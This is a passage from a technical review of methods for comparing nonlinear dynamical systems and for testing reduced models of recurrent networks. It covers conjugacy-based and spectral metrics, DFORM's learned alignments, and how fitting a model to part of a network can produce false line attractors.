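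For example, the two-variable network from that section, with coupling b = 4.9 and a step of one time unit, has the matrix F = (0.905, 0.898; 0, 0.007), and the reduced model z' = −0.1z has G = 0.905. For the correct encoder, z = x + y, P is the row (1, 1), so PF and GP both equal (0.905, 0.905) and the score is zero. For the encoder z = x, P is (1, 0), so PF is (0.905, 0.898) but GP is (0.905, 0). The score of 0.898 correctly shows that this encoder does not fit the reduced equation.

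### Tests on relabelled systems

Godara and colleagues compared CSA with DSA on ten logistic maps, x → kx(1 − x), with k evenly spaced from 2 to 4. The map has a single stable state at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. They relabelled each map with h_θ(x) = x + θ sin(πx) and fitted matrices to the original and relabelled versions, using the same list of sines and cosines. They then measured the distance from every original map to every relabelled one. If relabelling has no effect on a method, this grid of distances should match the grid of distances among the original maps.

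As θ increased from 0 to 0.30, the correlation between the two grids fell below 0.5 for DSA but stayed close to 1 for CSA. CSA also recovered θ approximately. In a second test, the maps stayed the same but one side used Legendre polynomials instead of sines and cosines.

| Different functions, same maps | CSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reference grid | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| Normalised error | 0.212 | 0.741 |

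These measures show whether a method preserves the pattern of distances, not whether it gives conjugate systems a distance of zero. Adding 1 to every distance would leave the correlation unchanged, and the normalised error also allows for such shifts.

The reference pattern is not a test of topological conjugacy. The four maps with k strictly between 2 and 3, out of the ten, are all topologically conjugate to one another, so a perfect test of conjugacy would put them at distance zero. No h_θ can relate them, because every h_θ is smooth and a smooth relabelling preserves the slope at the stable state, which is 2 − k and so differs between the maps. CSA with this family can only detect relabellings that belong to the family.

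The next experiment used delay embedding, as DSA normally does. The original systems were simple contractions in which the distance from ½ shrinks by a factor r of 0.5 or 0.8 at every step. Godara and colleagues relabelled them with

h(x) = x − (a/2πn) sin(2πn(x − ½)),

where a sets the strength of the distortion and n the number of ripples. They recorded 50 trajectories of 150 steps per system and used 100 delays and a rank of 20. When they varied a and n, the CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance, divided by the square root of the rank, rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8 once the distortion was substantial. Raising the rank did not help, as the section on fitted operators mentioned.

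Much of this comes from the recorded variables. The original contraction's recording is a constant plus one component that decays as rᵗ. The copy's recording is a curved function of the same decaying quantity, so it also contains components such as r³ᵗ and r⁵ᵗ, which a rotation cannot add to the original's recording. For r = 0.8, the original needed only rank 2, while the copy's prediction error fell by about four orders of magnitude between ranks 2 and 8.

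The size of the effect may differ in the original version of DSA, because Godara and colleagues leave out its rescaling step. DSA was also largely insensitive to the deformation of the ring network described earlier, which is another nonlinear relabelling. The sensitivity to relabelling therefore depends on the system and the settings. To measure it for a particular network, one can apply a known invertible nonlinear function to the network's recordings and compute the DSA distance between the transformed and original recordings. The mechanism has not changed, so any distance is a false mismatch. A reduced model at a similar distance from the network may differ from it only in its coordinates.

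### What CSA needs to know in advance

The main limit of these experiments is that CSA always searched a family containing the true relabelling, whereas DSA had no such advantage. The experiments show that CSA can recognise a conjugacy of a known form, but not that it can find an unknown one. The systems also had only one variable, and the families had one or two adjustable parameters. For larger systems, Godara and colleagues suggest invertible neural networks as a flexible family, but do not test them. The delay version also evaluates the step map at new states, which is possible with a trained network but not with recordings alone.

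A larger family makes it more likely that the true relabelling is included, but it can also create false matches. Suppose one system shrinks its state by 10% per step and the other by 50%, and both lists contain a constant and the state itself. Then F is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9, and G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.5. If the family includes h(x) = εx for every positive ε, P is diagonal with entries 1 and ε, and the score is

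0.4ε / √(1 + ε²).

At ε = 0.01 this is only 0.004, although one system's memory lasts far longer than the other's. The relabelling has squeezed all the first system's states close to the second's fixed point, where states barely change. The relabellings in the experiments avoid this because they map the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. With a learned relabelling or encoder, one should check that the relabelled states cover the region the reduced model is meant to describe.

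### Comparing eigenvalues without an alignment

A change of basis preserves a matrix's eigenvalues, so one can compare them without searching for an alignment. *Metric on Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Perron-Frobenius Operators* (Ishikawa, Fujii and colleagues, 2018) develops an operator-based distance for nonlinear systems that includes several earlier measures based on angles between subspaces. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) uses the eigenvalues alone. It pairs the eigenvalues of two fitted Koopman operators to minimize the total difference, which is a form of optimal transport distance.

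The method correctly matched two optimisation algorithms that mathematicians had already proved conjugate. When Redman and colleagues randomly shuffled the eigenvalues between the two, 25% of the shuffles gave a distance at least as large as the real one, so they could not distinguish the two sets of eigenvalues. When they compared either algorithm with a third, non-conjugate one, no shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one.

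Redman and colleagues cite a theorem that two systems, each in the basin of a stable fixed point, are conjugate if and only if their Koopman eigenvalues are equal. The theorem does not cover most of the interesting cases for a memory network, which has several basins. Recordings from one basin of a network that stores a bit can give the same eigenvalues as recordings from a system with only one stable state. The theorem also does not cover systems with continuous spectra, such as many chaotic ones.

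For reduced models, the most useful part of this approach is how it handles systems of different sizes. If the eigenvalues of one system are a subset of the other's, a non-invertible map may turn the larger system into the smaller one. The exact one-variable model of the uncoupled network, from the section on fitted operators, correctly passes this subset test, whereas DSA with zero-padding counted it as different from the network. A model of the fast variable alone would also pass, so one still has to check that the model describes the relevant part of the network.

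Glaz (2024), in *Efficient pseudometrics for data-driven comparisons of nonlinear dynamical systems*, pointed out before Godara and colleagues that orthogonal alignment generally gives conjugate systems a nonzero distance. He instead aligns Koopman eigenfunctions, which are functions that each time step multiplies by a constant. When these are all scaled to the same amplitude, a unitary alignment is enough for conjugate systems with discrete eigenvalues. Glaz combines the error in the eigenfunctions' trajectories with the error in the eigenvalues, and standard matrix methods compute both without a slow search. His proof that conjugate systems get a distance of zero uses only the equality of their eigenvalues, so non-conjugate systems with equal eigenvalues can also get zero.

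### Matching eigenvalues and eigenspaces

Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025), in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein Metric for Operator Representations of Dynamical Systems*, add information about direction. They describe each operator by its eigenvalues and the eigenspace that belongs to each one. The cost of matching an eigenvalue λ and eigenspace V to λ' and V' is

η|λ − λ'| + (1 − η)d(V, V'),

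where d measures the difference between the eigenspaces and η, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Optimal transport then finds the cheapest overall matching.

The result depends on the coordinates of the state. Germain and colleagues assume that all the systems share one state space, and their distance is zero only if the operators are identical, so even swapping two units of a network can produce a false mismatch. The result does not depend on the order of the eigenvalues or on the basis chosen for each eigenspace. It also doesn't depend on the recording interval, as long as the recordings capture the relevant time scales, because the method converts eigenvalues per step into rates per unit of time.

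The next table compares the three approaches on small examples. The DSA values are for the matrices without rescaling, and the last column uses η = 0.5.

| Pair of step matrices | Smoothly conjugate? | DSA | Eigenvalues only | Spectral-Grassmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0; 0, 0.9) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| (0.9, 0; 0, 0.5) and (0.9, 1; 0, 0.5) | yes | 0.85 | 0 | above 0 |
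| (0.9, 0; 0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1; 0, 0.9) | no | 1 | 0 | needs an extension to matrices without a full set of eigenvectors |

Two separately trained networks have no common order of units, so the Spectral-Grassmann distance is unsuitable for comparing their raw activity. It is better suited to a network and a reduced model with a known encoder, because the encoded activity E(x) and the model's state z share the same coordinates. It can then detect the temporary growth in the second row, which eigenvalues alone miss.

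Germain and colleagues first tested their distance on a signal made of two oscillations, at 0.5 and 1 Hz. When they changed the frequency or decay rate of the faster oscillation, their distance grew almost in proportion to the change, while the eigenvalue-only distance rose and fell as the frequency increased. When they varied the recording rate from 100 to 300 Hz, their distance stayed low and nearly constant.

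They then used it to classify recordings in 14 datasets, including body movements and medical signals. It had the highest accuracy on all 14, averaging 69%, compared with 56% for eigenspaces alone and 35% for eigenvalues alone. This does not show that it would recognise a shared mechanism in different coordinates, because recordings within each dataset have the same channels. Their eigenspaces are therefore directly comparable, and a difference in direction can help identify the class. The tests also did not include DSA or trained recurrent networks.

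Comparing rates instead of eigenvalues still barely distinguishes slow memories from one another, a problem DSA has at short recording intervals. Decay rates differ by only 0.009 per step between time constants of 100 and 1,000 steps, but by 0.5 per step between time constants of 1 and 2 steps, and this imbalance is the same at every recording interval. Comparing the logarithms of the time constants would correct it, because a tenfold error would then count equally for fast and slow components.

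## Aligning a large network with a small template by a learned change of coordinates

In DFORM ("Diffeomorphic vector field alignment FOR learned Models"), Chen and colleagues train an invertible neural network to find the relabelling, whereas Godara and colleagues search a family of relabellings chosen in advance. DFORM uses the equations of both systems and does not need to simulate trajectories, so it suits a researcher who has the trained network. One version aligns two systems of the same size, and another aligns a large network with a small model, called a template.

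### Carrying a flow field into new coordinates

Let φ be a smooth, invertible map from the states x of one system to the states y of another. The pushforward of the first system's flow field f is the same flow written in the new coordinates:

f̂(y) = ∂φ(x) f(x), where x = φ⁻¹(y).

The velocity at y is the velocity at the matching state x multiplied by the Jacobian of the map at x. For example, φ(x) = 2x turns x' = x − x³ into y' = y − y³/4 and moves the stable fixed points from ±1 to ±2.

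DFORM looks for a map that makes the pushforward point in the same direction as the second system's flow field, g. At a state y with n variables, its orbital similarity loss is

J(y) = (1/n) ‖ f̂(y)/‖f̂(y)‖ − g(y)/‖g(y)‖ ‖² = (2/n)(1 − cos α),

where α is the angle between the two velocities. If the loss is zero everywhere, the systems have the smooth form of orbital equivalence from the first section, which ignores speed.

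In one variable, the loss compares only signs, so any two models with a single stable state can match, whatever their time constants. For a reduction like the decision network's polynomial, a perfect score would confirm the number, order and stability of the fixed points but would not measure how fast the network reaches a decision.

### Building and scoring the map

The map first applies a linear layer, Hx + b, which can rotate, stretch, shift or reflect the state space. It then moves the result for one unit of time along a flow field v learned by a small neural network, a construction known as a neural differential equation. Running v backwards undoes this second step, so the map is invertible as long as H is. The linear layer is necessary because a flow alone cannot produce a reflection.

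Chen and colleagues train the linear layer first and then both parts together. They can also add penalties that keep v small and H close to orthogonal. Their largest run with both parts, on two 100-dimensional systems, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

After training, DFORM gives two scores. The forward alignment is the average cosine between f̂ and g over sampled states of the second system. The backward alignment is the average cosine over the first system's states, after g is mapped back into that system's coordinates. The overall score, orbital similarity, is the lower of the two.

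Taking the lower score guards against a failure that *DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati et al., 2024) reports from an earlier version of the method. When one system had a single fixed point and the other had three, training sometimes squeezed all the first system's trajectories into a small region of the second where the flows agreed. For example, the map φ(x) = 1 + 0.1x from the system x' = −x to the system y' = y − y³ sends states x between −1 and 1 to values between 0.9 and 1.1. Both flows there lead to the stable state at y = 1, so the backward alignment is a perfect 1. For states y spread evenly from −2 to 2, the forward alignment is only 0.5, because the flows point in opposite directions between −1 and 0.

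Even the lower score depends on the sampled range. If y runs from −10 to 10, the systems disagree over a twentieth of the range instead of a quarter, and the forward alignment rises to 0.9, even though still only one of them stores a bit.

### How high a score has to be

Chen and colleagues first tested DFORM with only its linear layer, on pairs of random linear systems. When a linear map related the two systems, the forward alignment stayed above 0.95 even in 128 dimensions. Other pairs shared only the number of growing and decaying directions, so a continuous change of coordinates could match their trajectories but a linear one could not. The alignment for these pairs was mostly above 0.8.

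They then compared 16-dimensional systems with 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 growing directions. The average similarity was generally above 0.8 when two systems had the same number of growing directions, and it fell steadily as the difference in number grew. This supports using the score to detect large differences in stability, but the test did not include differences of one to three directions.

A difference in one direction is much harder to detect. Suppose that all 16 directions of one system decay at the same rate, and that the other system is identical except that one direction grows at that rate. Over states drawn equally from all directions, the average cosine is

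1 − 2/16 = 0.875

before any alignment, and training can only raise it. With 100 dimensions it is 0.98. Yet the first system has a stable resting state and the second has a saddle. A high score in many dimensions therefore has to go with a count of the unstable directions at each fixed point.

For nonlinear maps, the clearest test used two Van der Pol oscillators,

x' = y
y' = μ(1 − x²)y − x,

with μ = 0.2 and μ = 2. Both have a stable limit cycle, but the first is nearly circular and the second is strongly distorted. The linear layer alone reached a forward alignment of 0.904, and the full map reached 0.971, with a visibly better match between the cycles. In a separate test on 30 pairs of eight-dimensional systems related by random nonlinear maps, the linear version already scored above 0.9, and the full version did slightly but consistently better. A modest gain in the score can thus correspond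 to a clear improvement in the trajectories.

No smooth map could align the two oscillators exactly. Near the unstable fixed point at the origin, the eigenvalues are 0.1 ± 0.995i for μ = 0.2, so states spiral outwards, but for μ = 2 both eigenvalues equal 1 and there is no rotation. A smooth map that need not preserve speed can rescale the eigenvalues but cannot remove their imaginary parts. The limit cycles also have different periods, about 6.3 and 7.6 time units, but the score does not measure this difference.

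### Many maps give the same alignment

Even a perfect score does not identify a unique map. If a transformation ψ leaves the first system's flow field unchanged, applying ψ before φ gives a different map with the same pushforward. Moving every state a fixed time forward along its own trajectory is one such transformation. For a linear system x' = Ax, any invertible matrix that commutes with A is another.

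In tests on linear systems, DFORM often reached a high score with a map quite different from the one that had generated the pair. The score still correctly indicated that the two systems were equivalent. However, such a map may pair a network state with a model state that the network state's true counterpart reaches only later, so interpreting the pairing of individual states is risky without further checks.

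In nonlinear systems, the choice of map can change whether two systems are judged similar. The systems x' = x − x³ and y' = y − y³/4 are again an example. Their Jacobians at zero are both 1, and any scaling y = kx keeps them equal. The correct scaling is k = 2. With k = 1, the stable state x = 1 maps to y = 1, where the second system moves at speed 0.75. If all the samples lie between −0.9 and 0.9, both alignments are still 1, because the flows have opposite signs only between 1 and 2 and between −1 and −2.

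Chen and colleagues found the same problem in recurrent networks of 16 to 128 units. They transformed each network with a random matrix and aligned the original with the transformed copy. Some training runs matched the Jacobians at the origin almost perfectly but put the other stable states in the wrong places. Taking the best of five runs largely solved the problem. The stable states then aligned almost perfectly if the true transformation was orthogonal, and generally with a cosine above 0.9 if it was not.

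They chose the best run by how well it aligned the stable states, so this remedy requires finding those states first. One can search for all of a trained network's fixed points, apply the learned map to each, and check that the reduced model is at rest at the resulting point.

This problem extends beyond DFORM. Chen and colleagues prove that any method that aligns only the linear parts of two systems can mismatch their other fixed points, even if it first expands the state into a longer list of functions. DSA rules out most of the alternative alignments by allowing only rotations and reflections, few of which leave a typical system unchanged. This restriction also causes the false mismatches described in the previous section.

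### A line attractor between two other memories

To see how the score behaves near a bifurcation, Chen and colleagues compared five versions of the two-unit line attractor from the section on memory rings. Two of the versions are monostable and two are multistable. While both units are active, the stored difference d changes as follows:

| Version | Flow along the line | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
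| Strongly monostable | d' = −0.9d | 1 stable |
| Weakly monostable | d' = −0.3d | 1 stable |
| Line attractor | d' = 0 | a continuous line |
| Weakly multistable | d' = 0.3d | 2 stable, 1 saddle |
| Strongly multistable | d' = 0.9d | 2 stable, 1 saddle |

After nonlinear alignment, the two monostable versions were almost perfectly similar, and so were the two multistable ones. The monostable versions were much less similar to the multistable ones. The line attractor was quite similar to both groups, although it is topologically equivalent to neither.

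The score therefore mixes topology with geometric closeness. In all five systems, states move quickly towards the line, and this motion determines the direction of the flow at most sampled states. In the weakly monostable version, states move faster along the line than towards it only where they are less than about a seventh as far from the line as from the middle. That narrow band has little effect on an average over the whole plane, even though the memory depends entirely on the dynamics there.

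Chen and colleagues regard the result as evidence that orbital similarity captures functional similarity, because slightly perturbed line attractors do behave alike for a while. But the score doesn't take trial length into account, so it can't measure how long they behave alike. The two monostable versions also get nearly perfect scores, although the memory's time constant is 3.3 time units in one and 1.1 in the other, so a reduced model that forgot three times too fast would still score well.

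DFORM has a speed-sensitive mode for such cases. It compares the velocities without first scaling them to unit length, so the loss reaches zero only if the systems are smoothly conjugate. Chen and colleagues recommend this mode for continuous attractors and slow manifolds but report no experiments with it. Fast states would dominate the average, as they do in the squared error of unaligned flows.

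### Two tests for a smaller template

An invertible map cannot take 100 variables to two, so the version for unequal sizes keeps all 100. It rearranges them into new coordinates φ(x) = (y, z), in which y has as many variables as the template g, and z holds the rest. Chen and colleagues then use two tests:

- **The projection test** cuts the pushforward down to its y part. At every sampled network state, this part has to point along g(y), whatever the value of z.
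- **The surface test** pads the template with zeros. On the surface z = 0, the network's whole velocity has to point along the padded template, which makes the surface invariant.

Apart from speed, these are the encoder and decoder conditions from the first section. The encoder takes x to y, and the decoder takes y to φ⁻¹(y, 0).

A reduced model can pass the surface test but fail the projection test. The two-variable network from the first section, with b = 4.9, and its reduction z' = −0.1z pass the surface test in their original coordinates. But when x and y are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the average cosine in the projection test is only about 0.01. With the corrected encoder, x + y, the pair passes both tests exactly.

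The reverse happens in Otto and colleagues' system with the coordinates (x₁, x₂ − x₁²). The projection test is exact, but the surface is the nearly invariant parabola from the section on flow fields, where the average cosine was only 0.72. Researchers should report the two scores separately because a reduced model with a good projection score may still decode to the wrong activity.

During training, the map can affect which states enter these averages. It can then lower the loss by squeezing or stretching the sampled region instead of aligning the flows. Alongside the two tests, Chen and colleagues therefore keep loss terms that use fixed samples from both systems.

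### A hidden ring and a hidden limit cycle

Chen and colleagues tested template matching on two 18-dimensional systems with known answers. In the first, two of the variables followed

r' = r(1 − r²), θ' = 0.5 − |sin θ|,

which has an attracting ring with two stable points and two saddles on it. The other 16 variables formed a recurrent network with a single stable state. A random orthogonal matrix then mixed all 18 variables. With only its linear layer, DFORM reached a similarity above 0.9 in the two projected dimensions. When Chen and colleagues mapped the template's fixed points back into the large system, both the stable points and the saddles landed very close to their true positions.

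The second system contained a limit cycle that attracts states within its own plane but repels them in some directions among the other 16 dimensions. Simulated trajectories leave such a saddle cycle, so they do not reveal it. Root-finding is also of little help because it requires knowing the period. DFORM recovered the cycle after about 1,000 training batches, with nearly perfect similarity.

Both tests made DFORM's task considerably easier. The templates were exactly the dynamics that Chen and colleagues had hidden, and a linear map was enough to recover them. The training samples were also drawn from around the hidden ring or cycle, at radii between 0.8 and 1.2 in a plane where the structure had radius 1. Someone investigating a trained network would not know where to sample. The results show that DFORM can locate a structure precisely once the template and the region are roughly right,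 so it is better suited to testing a candidate reduction than to finding one.

The second test also contains a serious false match. Its template, the standard equation for a stable oscillation, has a limit cycle that attracts every state except the one at the centre. In the 18-dimensional system, almost every trajectory leaves the cycle. The projection score is nearly perfect because it does not measure the other 16 dimensions. Testing a reduced model's prediction of a lasting oscillation requires pushing the network off the decoded cycle in many directions and checking that it returns.

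### Thirty models of brain activity

The largest application used 30 models of 100 units each, which an earlier study had fitted to brain scans of individual people at rest. Simulations had shown that 11 of the models have at least one stable limit cycle and the other 19 have two or four stable fixed points. Chen and colleagues used a linear map to align each model with a two-variable limit cycle and scored the match in the two projected dimensions.

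Models with a limit cycle scored high, and most of the others scored lower, with a boundary at about 0.8. Some models without a stable limit cycle also had high scores, which Chen and colleagues attribute to geometrically similar structure. The boundary came from the same 30 models it separates, so it would need testing on new models before anyone used it as a cut-off.

A ring that is almost a limit cycle shows how such a false match can arise. Suppose the network's flow around the ring is θ' = 0.99 − |sin θ| and the template's is θ' = 1. Their directions disagree only on two short arcs covering 9% of the ring. For states spread evenly around the ring, the average cosine is 0.82, just above the boundary. But the network's flow has two stable fixed points, so the network comes to rest while the template keeps moving around the ring.

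Sampling the states where the network settles would lower this score, because many of them would lie on the arcs next to the stable points where the flows disagree. Chen and colleagues recommend sampling this way for fitted models, and in the brain study they drew samples from long simulations with a little noise. When they replaced 5%, 15% and 50% of the samples with random states centred on the origin, the limit cycles matched less well and the two groups' scores moved closer together.

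### When training misses an alignment that exists

A low score can also occur because the search failed to find a good alignment. In the 2024 version, Chen and colleagues took 30 Van der Pol oscillators and 30 systems with two stable states, and made a linearly transformed copy of each. A perfect alignment existed for every pair, but the best score from three training runs exceeded 0.99 for only 22 of the oscillators and 26 of the bistable systems.

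That version used a different kind of invertible network and did not train a linear layer first, so the current failure rate may be lower. The risk of failure remains, since the current experiments often keep the best of several runs. One can measure this risk for a particular network by transforming the network with a known map H, which gives the copy y' = Hf(H⁻¹y), and training DFORM on the network and its copy. The true score is 1, so if training reaches only 0.9, a score of 0.9 for a reduced model of the same size is no evidence that it differs from the network. For a smaller template, one can embed the template's own equations in a larger system, as Chen and colleagues did, and check what score training reaches.

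### Matching trajectories instead of directions

*Dynamical Archetype Analysis* (Ságodi and Park, 2025) also learns an invertible map with a neural differential equation, but it matches trajectories in time. It compares a network with a small library of ideal systems, or archetypes: a single fixed point, a pair of stable states, a bounded line attractor, a ring attractor and a limit cycle. For each one, it maps the network's starting state into the archetype, runs the archetype, and maps the resulting trajectory back. The loss is the mean squared distance between this prediction and the observed trajectory. An adjustable parameter, such as a limit cycle's frequency, can compensate for a simple difference in speed.

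The method gives two numbers, the remaining trajectory distance and the complexity of the map. The complexity is the integral of ‖∂Φ(x) − I‖ over the states, which is zero if the map Φ changes nothing. Reporting both makes it harder to mistake a poor match for a good one when the map is elaborate. Merely doubling the units counts as complex under this formula, so one should first put both systems on a common scale.

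Because the comparison covers a fixed length of time, it handles nearly continuous attractors differently from a test of fixed points. When Ságodi and Park added a small random flow to a ring attractor, its continuum of fixed points broke up at once, but the distance from the ideal ring grew only gradually. They also give a bound. If two flow fields differ by at most δ, and nearby trajectories separate at a rate of at most L, then trajectories from the same state are at most

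δ(e^(Lt) − 1)/L

apart after time t. With δ = 0.01 and L = 1, this is 0.06 after 2 time units but 220 after 10. The bound is therefore useful only for short tasks, and for longer ones the trajectory error has to be measured.

In tests, a network trained to track a heading was closest to the ring attractor, and three kinds of oscillator were closest to the limit cycle. DSA did not clearly make either match. A system with two separate line attractors, which had no counterpart in the library, was closest to the archetype with two stable states. The nearest archetype can therefore be a wrong description, so the size of the remaining distance matters as well as the ranking.

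Smooth prototype equivalence (Friedman, Moriel and colleagues, 2025, *Characterizing Nonlinear Dynamics via Smooth Prototype Equivalences*) is closer to DFORM. It uses the direction-only loss from the 2024 version of DFORM, but needs only a sample of states and their velocities, which may be noisy. It fits a separate map to each candidate system and chooses the candidate with the smallest loss. With only 50 velocities from a two-variable system, it distinguished a stable fixed point from a limit cycle about 70% of the time.

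For systems with more variables, Friedman and colleagues add decaying dimensions to the candidate, so that a stable limit cycle in the model must correspond to one that attracts from every direction. This would penalise the match with the saddle cycle that passes DFORM's projection test. The method is less suited to memories. In Ságodi and Park's comparison, it put a deformed ring attractor far from its true position, probably because states on the ring do not move and so give the loss no direction to match. The method was designed for systems whose behaviour survives small changes, which excludes ideal rings.

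They also offer a check worth applying to any learned alignment. They repeatedly discarded a random half of the data, refitted the map and recorded where it placed the limit cycle. The cycle stayed in nearly the same place when the candidate rotated in the same direction as the system, but its position varied significantly more when the candidate rotated in the opposite direction, which their maps could not reverse. If a reduced model's fixed points or limit cycle move around the network's state space from one fit to the next, the model has probably matched the sample of states rather than the dynamics.

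## Models fitted to part of a network: matching activity with the wrong mechanism

The alignment methods in the previous section need the network's equations. Neuroscientists usually have only recordings, often from a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit, and they fit a small recurrent model to them. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a model can match the recorded activity very closely and still have attractors that the original circuit lacks. The same mismatch can occur when a reduced model is fitted to a sample of units from an artificial network.

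### A chain that looks like a line attractor

Qian and colleagues built two circuits of 500 units that add up an input over time. Both follow

τx' = −x + Wx + bu(t),

where τ is the time constant of a single unit. An eigenvalue λ of W gives the circuit a time constant of τ/(1 − λ). In the first circuit, one eigenvalue is 0.999 and the others are 0.2, so one time constant is 1,000τ and the rest are 1.25τ. This is an approximate line attractor.

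The second circuit is a feedforward chain. Each activity pattern directly excites the next one and the final one, but no pattern excites itself. Every eigenvalue of W is zero, so every time constant is τ. The chain retains an input only because the signal takes time to travel along it.

Qian and colleagues recorded 25 units (5%) from each circuit for 50τ. They fitted a linear model with five hidden variables to each recording and gave it the true input, so unknown inputs could not cause an error. The fitted activity matched the recordings very well in both cases. They then tested for a line attractor with a score, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. Earlier studies had taken a score above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest.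 The true scores are 9.6 for the line attractor and 0 for the chain.

A chain of five variables can hold a signal for only about 5τ. To reproduce a longer memory, a model this small needs an eigenvalue close to 1, whatever mechanism the original circuit uses.

### Why missing units lengthen the time constants

Qian and colleagues derived the error exactly for linear circuits in which every unit receives independent noise of equal strength. Let P select the recorded units and let S be the covariance matrix of all the units. For a long recording, and without regularisation, the fitted weights are

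Ŵ = (PWSPᵀ)(PSPᵀ)⁻¹.

Fitting a model to part of a network means regressing the recurrent input to the recorded units on their activity. Some of that input comes from unrecorded units, but the fit attributes all of it to the recorded ones.

Two units are enough to see the effect. Suppose unit 2 excites unit 1 with weight w, there are no other connections, and we record only unit 1. In units of x₂'s variance, the variance of x₁ is 1 + w²/2 and the covariance of x₁ and x₂ is w/2. The regression therefore gives unit 1 a connection to itself of strength

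ŵ = w(w/2)/(1 + w²/2) = w²/(2 + w²),

and a time constant of τ/(1 − ŵ) = τ(1 + w²/2). The true time constant is τ for any w. The fitted one is 1.5τ for w = 1 and 9τ for w = 4.

In a longer chain, the fitted time constant can be long without strong connections. If every weight is 1 and we record only the last unit, the same formula gives a time constant of 3.5τ for a chain of 10 units, 11τ for 100 and 25τ for 500. Qian and colleagues prove a similar result for any fixed number of recorded units at the end of the chain. As the chain gets longer, the fitted model approaches a short chain in which self-excitation of the first unit replaces the long unrecorded part. In that limit, the self-excitation has strength 1, so the first unit's activity never decays.

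They also studied low-rank circuits in which one set of patterns excites another but receives nothing back. All the eigenvalues of the circuit's weight matrix are again zero. A model fitted to 5% of the units had a line attractor when the circuit's weight matrix had rank 2, and a plane of nearly fixed points when it had rank 3.

In nonlinear networks, the error can create new attractors. With tanh units, an eigenvalue of W with a real part above 1 makes the resting state unstable. One of the test networks had rank 2 and eigenvalues of 0.5 ± 0.5i, so small disturbances spiraled back to rest. Models fitted to 5% or 10% of its units had limit cycles instead. Qian and colleagues got this result with four fitting methods, including backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks. In a related test, adding 200 hidden units to the fitted model did not solve the problem.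 Someone with the original network can check for a false limit cycle by switching off that network's noise and seeing whether its oscillation stops.

### When the error shrinks

The overestimate depends on non-normality, the property that produces the temporary growth described in an earlier section. Qian and colleagues prove that if W is normal, no fitted time constant exceeds the longest true one. In the two-unit example, w measures the departure from normality, and at w = 0.2 the error is only 2%.

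A normal circuit can still produce an error in the other direction. Take a symmetric W with the line attractor's eigenvalues, and suppose the slow pattern is spread evenly over the units. The formula then gives these time constants:

| Units recorded | Longest fitted time constant | Other fitted time constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51τ | 1.25τ |
| 50% | 501τ | 1.25τ |
| 100% | 1,000τ | 1.25τ |

When fitted to 5% of the network, the model correctly has a single slow direction, but activity along it decays about twenty times too fast. This error would not be apparent from the model's line attractor score of 5.4.

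Recording more units helps in both kinds of circuit, and the formula returns W exactly when every unit is recorded. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) adds that very sparse samples can give a wrong reconstruction even when the true equations and weights are known, because the result depends on which units are sampled.

However, recording every unit is not enough if the model has too few variables. Researchers often choose the smallest number of variables that explains most of the variance. Qian and colleagues found that this rule would select at most two for either integrator, and that fitting a model that small to the chain wrongly produces a line attractor, even when all 500 units are included. The rule therefore biases the result toward a slow attractor before fitting begins, even when the full network is known. Researchers can check for this by increasing the number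 of variables and seeing whether the long time constant remains.

### Why a score on the recorded activity inherits the error

If a model reproduces the statistics of the recorded activity, any metric that uses only that activity will show a match. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* also warns that accurate reconstruction of neural activity can be an unreliable sign of accurate dynamics. Adding delays does not necessarily help. Qian and colleagues plotted delay-embedded activity from their two integrators and saw no clear difference, although they did not compute DSA distances.

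Different mechanisms can produce activity with identical statistics. In the earlier example, x(t + 1) = ax(t) + u(t), where u has its own memory c, swapping a and c leaves the statistics of x unchanged. If u is an unrecorded unit of the same network, no metric computed from recordings of x, however long, can distinguish a = 0.5 and c = 0.9 from a = 0.9 and c = 0.5.

Pushing x can distinguish a = 0.5 from a = 0.9. If we add 1 to x and leave u alone, the average deviation after five steps is 0.03 with a = 0.5 and 0.59 with a = 0.9. This works even though we still record only x, because the push breaks the usual relation between x and the hidden unit.

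The two-unit circuit shows why a fitted model gets this wrong. With w = 4, when unit 1 spontaneously deviates by 1, unit 2 deviates by 0.22 on average and keeps exciting unit 1. A direct push to unit 1 comes without that deviation in unit 2, so unit 1 doesn't receive the extra excitation.

| Time | After a direct push | After a spontaneous deviation | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1τ | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
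| 1τ | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2τ | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

The fitted model correctly predicts the next moment of spontaneous activity, but not the response to a push. In this small example, predicting spontaneous activity further ahead would also reveal the error. A model with more variables can fit the time course of spontaneous activity better and still predict the response to a push incorrectly.

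### Recovering the hidden states of a neuron but not their dynamics

One might hope that a model is safe once it recovers the unrecorded variables as well. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, published in 1952, allows a test. It describes a neuron by its voltage V and three "gates", n, m and h, which control the flow of ions through the membrane. Each gate g relaxes towards a value that depends on the voltage:

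g' = (g∞(V) − g)/τ_g(V).

In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained models on 2,080 simulated recordings of current and voltage, but no gate data. Each model had between one and six hidden variables and used 15 milliseconds of history to predict the next 20. After training, Zang and colleagues fitted a map from the hidden variables and voltage to the gates. They then used the map's derivatives to convert the model's velocities into gate velocities, and compared these with the velocities given by the true equations.

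The table gives R² for the fast gate m while the experimenter holds the voltage constant between steps. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no better than predicting the mean.

| System | Value of m | Velocity of m |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 3 hidden variables | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| Model with 5 hidden variables | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| Model with 6 hidden variables | 0.994 | 0.109 |
| True gates in known linear coordinates | 1.000 | 0.995 |
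| True gates in known nonlinear coordinates | 1.000 | 0.970 |

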